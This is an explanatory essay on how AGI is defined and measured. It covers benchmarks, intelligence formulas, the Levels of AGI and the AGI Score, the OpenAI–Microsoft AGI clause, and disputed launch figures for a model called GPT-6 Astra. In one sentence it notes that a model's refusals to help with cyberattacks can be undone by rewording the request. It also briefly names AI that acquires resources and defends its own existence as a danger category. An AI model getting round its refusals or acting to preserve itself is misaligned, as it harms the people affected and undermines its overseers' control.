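Good performance can also suggest more competence than a system has. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen before. The three writers deny that this shows abstract thought or flexible reasoning beyond the task.

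Kei-Sing Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, draws a different lesson from another experiment, in which pigeons trained for 15 to 30 days classified slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. Ng, who is not the Andrew Ng of the Turing-AGI Test, defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept after being given some. By that definition the pigeons are intelligent, though their intelligence is largely limited to tissue slides. Even a system that relies on memorisation can qualify if its output is right, which contradicts Block. The two sides disagree about whether a single skill should be called "intelligence", but not about what pigeons can do.

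Marcus and his co-authors have better evidence from a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. They take this as proof that similar behaviour can hide different processes, but the behaviour also differed, and a test that recorded confidence would have revealed the difference.

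### Is there one general ability?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can look for such an ability by calculating the one number per person that best summarises a set of test results. This number typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

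Krakauer repeated the analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. For 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one number accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found a share of about 66% in a larger study of 591 models.

The general factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. Krakauer suggests that these models are especially good at long searches for an answer, as in mathematics, and that this ability is separate from breadth of knowledge. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence.

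Even a strong general factor doesn't prove that a single ability underlies the scores. Newer models have had more computing power and better training than older ones and beat them at almost everything, so scores on different tests would rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older.

The method also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If all 19 models had scored zero on a test of long-term memory, that test would have added no variation, and the general factor would have looked just as strong.

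*Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities rather than a single thing. An AI may therefore have it in one sense but not in another.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the property it is meant to measure, which psychologists call a construct. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a benchmark for reasoning by analogy, which is valid to the extent that its scores predict how well a system reasons by analogy more generally. Mitchell thinks most AI benchmarks fail this standard because they predict real-world performance poorly.

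Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, so psychologists judge a reasoning test by what its scores correlate with. The scores should agree with those from other reasoning tests, including tests in a different format, and should depend very little on irrelevant factors such as vocabulary size. If a model's score falls sharply when the questions are reworded, the benchmark was probably measuring familiarity with the wording.

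Much of the doubt about AI benchmarks comes from the difference between intelligence and achievement. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that nobody considers a competent adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject she has never encountered. A benchmark score depends on both capacity and exposure, so a model can get the same low score because it cannot reason or because its training data did not cover the subject.

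In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) conclude that the evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. That was a fair reading in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that leading models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. However, nobody outside the companies that develop these models knows how much they had practised on similar games.

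### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without choosing any particular tests. In 2007 they described it informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far.
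- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with the total reward in each limited to 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
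- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earned the full reward in one 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 100 times as high as an agent that did the same in ten 20-bit environments.

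This definition does not involve people, so it can rank agents far above the human level. Narrow skill adds little to an agent's score, because chess, for example, is only one of infinitely many environments. The definition considers only behaviour, so a lookup table with the right entries would score the same as an agent that thought.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K(μ), a computer would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right environment or run for ever without doing so. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness instead estimated the score by testing agents on a random sample of short programs.

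The result also depends on the programming language. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 100 in another, which would divide its weight by 2⁹⁰. Programmers can design a language that gives almost all the weight to environments where a favoured agent does well. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective in this sense.

Even with an ordinary programming language, the weights have little to do with what people value. Simulating a restaurant would take an enormously long program, so an agent's ability to run a restaurant would hardly affect its score. Ng adds that the definition is hard to apply to systems that generate pictures or videos, because these systems often have no clear environment, goal or reward.

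### Levels of AGI

The two best-known practical definitions of AGI compare AI with people. One is Google DeepMind's scale, which Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues published in *Levels of AGI* in 2023. It classifies a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
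| Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A separate scale covers autonomy, from AI that people use as a tool to fully autonomous agents. This distinguishes a system's ability from how much freedom its users give it.

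The paper puts current systems at the lowest level of AGI, although Krakauer describes it as rating them as narrow AI. Todd notes that its 2025 update still did not class any of them as competent. That update came out before GPT-6 Astra.

Morris and colleagues wanted the tasks to be realistic and to cover metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. But they did not publish a list of tasks or specify how many a system has to do. Two evaluators could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still put it at different levels.

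### The AGI Score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

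| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

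The definition specifies tasks and gives sample questions but doesn't set a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. To test memory storage, for example, an evaluator might mention an address in the morning and ask for it in the afternoon, or show the system a film and ask about its plot a week later. This flexibility makes the score harder to game, but two graders may score the same system differently.

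The profile is very uneven, or "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that workarounds can hide such gaps. A model that can process a very long text may seem to remember a whole project because all of it fits in the input, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Web search can likewise hide a model's tendency to invent facts.

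Whether a workaround should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer won't mind if an agent remembers a client's preferences by reading its own notes, as long as it does so reliably. A scientist comparing the agent's memory with a person's might object that note-taking is a different ability. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but very much doubted it would reach 100% on every ability.

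### What an average hides

Two systems with very different abilities can have the same AGI Score. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in long-term memory storage scores 90%, as does a system with nine-tenths of full marks in all ten. The second is slightly below standard at everything, while the first can't retain what it learns from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues also give the example of a system with no memory storage to warn that their total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside it.

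In 1953, surgeons treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of his brain, and afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. His IQ was still above average, and most people would say that he kept his general intelligence, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. A single missing ability can likewise make an AI system useless, but that doesn't settle whether the system is intelligent.

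Using the lowest ability score as the overall score would expose the gap, since the first system would score zero and the second 90%. But a single bad measurement could then determine the overall score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, despite the large improvement between them.

The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 66% if knowledge, reading and mathematics counted double, and fall to 50% if the three kinds of memory counted double instead.

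Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every ability they test, which is a higher standard than "well-educated" suggests. Many college graduates would therefore score below 100%, and a deaf professor would lose marks for auditory processing.

### The argument in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Nature comment in February 2026 that AI already has general intelligence. They are the four scholars whose conclusion Johnson reported, and Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. Then they remove requirements that no person meets. They say a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or outperform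 all humans.

They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that machines deserve the same treatment. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates in a cascade of three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
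- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In their view, leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and general intelligence does not require the third, since very few people reach it. The mathematical proofs from later in 2026 have strengthened their case, because some would arguably qualify for the superhuman tier.

They answer most objections by comparing AI with people. They argue that a model can be intelligent even if it invents facts, since people have false memories too. It also doesn't need a body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor does it need to set its own goals, in their view, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent without doing so. They give less weight to models needing far more training data than children do, because a chess master who took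 ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in a year.

In the chess comparison, intelligence means the level of skill someone reaches. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in learning, and by that standard the player who became a master in one year is more intelligent. The four scholars and Chollet could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite conclusions about its intelligence.

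Readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, found other gaps in the argument. Daniel Story noticed that it begins with the tasks humans can do but later dismisses the demand for physical skills as bias towards humans, although controlling a body is one of the things human minds do. Will Conner objected that the oracle example asserts without argument that general intelligence doesn't require agency. Some experts disagree, because they think general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals in new situations.

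Marcus and his co-authors object that the argument changes the historical meaning of AGI, which emphasised flexible, reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis have since made one of their early 2026 objections much weaker, that AI's mathematical successes were mostly recombinations of known techniques applied to fairly obscure problems. Their point about reliability has held up better, because agents still need a lot of correction in real workplaces.

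### What a cascade inherits

Subasioglu and Subasioglu object more generally to the Nature argument. They argue that a cascade of tests can establish general intelligence only if each tier has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. They also doubt that conversation, olympiad problems and scientific discoveries all measure the same property, so the results may not add up to evidence for any single property.

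The objection is sound, but imperfect tests can still give stronger evidence together than alone if their faults differ, just as a list of tasks is stronger evidence when the results are independent. Conversation and olympiad problems partly share a weakness, because training on large amounts of similar text helps with both. Such training helps less with an undisclosed job or a newly invented game, so a cascade of tests that included them would be more convincing.

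Subasioglu and Subasioglu illustrate their point with ARC-AGI-2, where models that had mastered the previous version of the test scored in the low single digits. Leading models have since mastered ARC-AGI-2 too, but those low scores were a good reason at the time to doubt that high scores on the previous version had shown a general ability.

### General over which tasks?

Majumdar argues mathematically that choosing the tasks is unavoidable. For any finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average across all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task, because one weighting puts all the weight on that task. A system that scores zero on even one task therefore averages zero under some weighting. Everyone would score zero on some task, so no human is general in this absolute sense either.

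Majumdar's proof does not fully support the claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can undo a verdict of generality. The proof requires a change larger than the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If a definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system has no failures in the original mix, the system still counts as general after 1% of the weight moves to a task it cannot do. A tiny change is enough only when the system's failure rate is already close to the tolerated limit.

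The definitions described so far use very different weights. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, Hendrycks and colleagues give ten human abilities equal weight, and OpenAI's charter weights work by its economic value. A system could rank first under one of these definitions and second under another, even if both were applied correctly.

### Tests of usefulness and risk

Choosing the weights is much easier for someone who wants to know how useful a system is. An employer can weight tasks by how often they come up and how much a mistake costs. Validity is also easier to check. The employer can record several systems' test scores, put the systems to work for six months and see whether the scores predicted how well they worked. Nobody can do the same for intelligence, because there is no agreed independent measure of it.

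An employer mostly cares about a system's performance, meaning what it does with ordinary instructions, while a risk assessor has to find out what the system could do, which is closer to Block's idea of a capacity. A model that always refuses to help with a cyberattack may stop refusing after someone retrains it or rewords the request. Risk assessors should therefore give a model good tools, many attempts and strong encouragement, even though the resulting score would mislead a customer.

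Judging an AI system's economic value or danger doesn't require deciding whether it is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value from their definition of AGI because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They also define several dangerous kinds of AI separately, such as AI that can acquire resources and defend its own existence indefinitely, and note that these could arrive before or after AGI.

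Todd likewise recommends replacing "AGI" with more precise terms. One is "Automated Coder", which the forecasting group AI Futures defines as an AI that could replace an AGI project's whole software engineering staff. Another is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defines as AI capable of changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That definition focuses on what matters most to the public, but Todd admits that it does not help anyone tell in advance which systems will qualify.

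A list of specific abilities covers only the uses and dangers that somebody has thought of. The idea of general intelligence was supposed to fix this. If a system has a general ability, its scores on familiar tasks should predict how well it does on tasks that nobody has listed. Researchers can test this without settling what intelligence is. They could forecast a new model's scores on several unfamiliar kinds of work using only its existing results, publish the forecast, and then have the model do the work.

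## Who decides that a test has been passed?

Researchers can check a forecast of a model's performance without deciding whether the model is AGI, but a contract that depends on AGI requires somebody to give a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract from 2019 until 2026.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", mainly through Microsoft. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system.

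The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the wording of OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman's 2019 announcement had instead described a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to "the world-expert level". An AI could do most paid work without being a world expert in anything, so a system could meet one definition and not the other.

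This version of the rule gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since that would free its best technology from Microsoft's licence, and gave Microsoft a reason to deny the claim. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot. His criticism was reasonable, but Microsoft stood to lose the most from a declaration.

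By then the companies had reportedly added a condition about profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a 2023 agreement. Under the reported terms, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This figure comes from documents that OpenAI reportedly gave to investors and does not appear in the companies' own announcements. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the comparison with human workers.

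Profit is a poor measure of general ability, but the condition made sense as a contract term. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full, and OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. The rule would have rewarded profitability over intelligence. It might also have rewarded optimistic forecasts, since someone would have had to estimate how much a system was "able" to earn.

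### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI, but its exclusive rights would last only until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

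OpenAI therefore still gained from a successful declaration. Microsoft's interests were slightly more mixed than before, because it now owned about 27% of OpenAI. For every dollar of shared revenue that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would recover roughly 27 cents through its shares. Microsoft would still have been better off if the panel never approved a declaration.

The panel could prevent a premature declaration of AGI, which Fortune (2025) reported was Microsoft's main worry. But under the published terms it could only review a claim that OpenAI had already made, so it could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

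The rule would have rewarded any evidence that convinced the panel, and outsiders could not know what would convince it. The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* that the companies had published no clear definition of AGI, no criteria and no names of panel members. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged but explained neither.

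Two months later the companies replaced the trigger with dates. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI.

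Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Aguilera Briones is more careful, pointing out that the public terms do not show why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has any role. Either way, neither company can now change these payments by claiming or denying that AGI has arrived.

### Two declarations and no test

In September 2026, more than four months after the new terms took effect, Brockman spoke of the "AGI era". "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview that the AGI Society quotes. Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. Under the new terms, his remark was only an opinion, though a useful one for a company launching a product.

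Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, then announced on September 8 that "AGI has arrived". He also had an interest, since OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. It published the result on September 10 and warned that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Much of the evidence was indirect, and for Turing's imitation game the assessment relied on earlier GPT models.

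A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine. That condition sounded demanding when Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed it in 2001, but it may be far too easy to meet now, because the designers of a large neural network can rarely explain any particular thing it writes.

Astra's scores were uneven, and OpenAI reported most of them itself, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. The main exception was ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize ran the test and published a near-perfect score. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but declined to call it AGI.

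ARC Prize also has an interest in the outcome, because it builds tests of the remaining gap between AI and people and so needs a gap to exist. But its refusal is more credible than a rival company's would be, because it publicised Astra's success in the same post.

### Scores that changed after publication

TNW reports that Fortune's Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publishing it. Astra's rate of hallucination, or made-up information, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by 5:20 that afternoon, and later 4.2% again. OpenAI also changed the FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

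OpenAI raised the score it reported for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the ExploitBench test from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers cannot buy, and OpenAI told Fortune that it was considering going back to the lower score.

An earlier change had a more obvious source. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, while the live post gave it as 99.99%. ARC Prize had recorded 98.6% and 99.9% at different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one real result with a higher one, which it slightly overstated.

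TNW thinks the changes mostly favoured Astra, but the pattern is weaker than that. A higher score for Sol makes Astra's improvement look smaller, and two Anthropic scores on a health test went up. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while engineers are settling the model's configuration. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. OpenAI's explanation was that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

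Readers could not check that explanation for the hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the test. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers on a 100-question test, which could easily be luck, but 220 answers on a 10,000-question test, which would be practically impossible to get by luck.

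### Choosing, running and reporting the test

A company that announces its own result decides which test to use, which settings to run it under and which run to publish. Suppose it has four tests, three settings and two runs to choose from, making 24 combinations, and that each has a 5% chance of producing an impressive score the model doesn't deserve. If the results are independent, the chance of getting at least one such score is

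1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

If an outsider chooses the test, six combinations remain and the chance falls to 26%, or to 10% if the outsider also fixes the settings. Real results on the same test tend to rise and fall together, so 71% is probably too high, but the published score can still mislead without anyone lying.

The choice of test alone can greatly change a model's measured performance. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on a knowledge test by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, down from 92% for the model Astra replaced. Both of Astra's figures can be correct because the tests use different questions, but a buyer who saw only the first would think the model much more reliable.

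Artificial Analysis also gave Astra 61 on its general intelligence index, the same score as its predecessor. Astra did somewhat worse than the older model on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, which is closer to the charter's idea of AGI. These results do not suggest the start of a new era, but they also depend on choices Artificial Analysis made, and it replaced the index with a harder version the next day.

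### A framework for judging claims

Aguilera Briones designed a procedure for judging claims like Brockman's, called DAF-AGI. It comes from design science, a branch of research that builds tools for practical problems and evaluates how well they work. The user rates the definition behind a claim as high, partial or low on five questions:

1. Could competent judges run a test and agree on the result?
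2. Does the definition require breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust after seeing the results?
3. Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
5. Will the same rule still mean the same thing in a few years?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. The audit gets no rating, and the framework has no total score, because a high score for a technically excellent definition could hide a conflict of interest.

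Brockman's remark is hard to rate because it contains no definition. The table lists two ratings for it, the first for the remark as it stands and the second assuming he meant the charter's definition.

| Question | The remark alone | The remark with the charter's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Testable | Low: no result could contradict it | Partial: judges could measure the work, but the charter leaves the boundaries open |
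| Broad | Low: he could pick the tasks afterwards | Partial: "most" work implies breadth, but there is no fixed list of jobs |
| Clear about autonomy | Low: he did not mention it | Partial: "highly autonomous" gives judges nothing to check |
| Clear about the comparator | Low: he named none | Partial: human workers, but of unspecified skill and cost |
| Stable | Low: the meaning could change with the next model | Partial: there is no rule for updating the range of jobs |

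The ratings in the last column are those Aguilera Briones gave the charter, and the ones in the middle follow from the framework's scoring rules. Even the charter version does not yield a verdict, because Aguilera Briones considers economic definitions undecidable without evidence that AI can replace workers across many occupations, and OpenAI did not offer any for Astra. Brockman's 2019 description might suit Astra better, because Astra's results are much stronger in mathematics than in office work.

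The declaration does badly on the audit. OpenAI wrote the charter and gains sales and investment if people believe it has built AGI. Brockman gave the verdict himself. ARC Prize provided an outside check on one ability, but nobody had the authority to confirm or overturn the whole claim. OpenAI can also rewrite the charter at any time, although Willison found that the charter's definition of AGI had not changed since at least March 2019.

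None of this means Brockman is wrong, and critics also have interests that should be recorded. Gary Marcus, for example, has staked money and his reputation on his bet.

The framework's author chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did all the scoring, and admits that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree. They might well disagree about Chollet's definition, for example. The framework rates it highly for its comparator, an ordinary person facing a new puzzle. But ARC Prize's "100%" for humans on the games referred to a panel, and ARC Prize changed the human baseline soon after the launch. Someone else could reasonably rate the comparator as partial.

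A bigger limitation is that the framework provides no way to choose between definitions. At most, it can show people who disagree about Astra that their disagreement is about the standard, not the model's abilities.

### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

Aguilera Briones worries most about governments that adopt definitions written by AI companies. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it no longer suited them, but a country that had copied a company's threshold into its own rules would have no say in later changes.

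An executive order of September 29, 2026 told US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI, so a system does not have to be more capable than before to qualify for the new name. An agency that reports using Super Intelligence may be using a leading model or a simple program that sorts forms. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed the same day, is likewise not evidence that anyone in government believes a superintelligent system exists.
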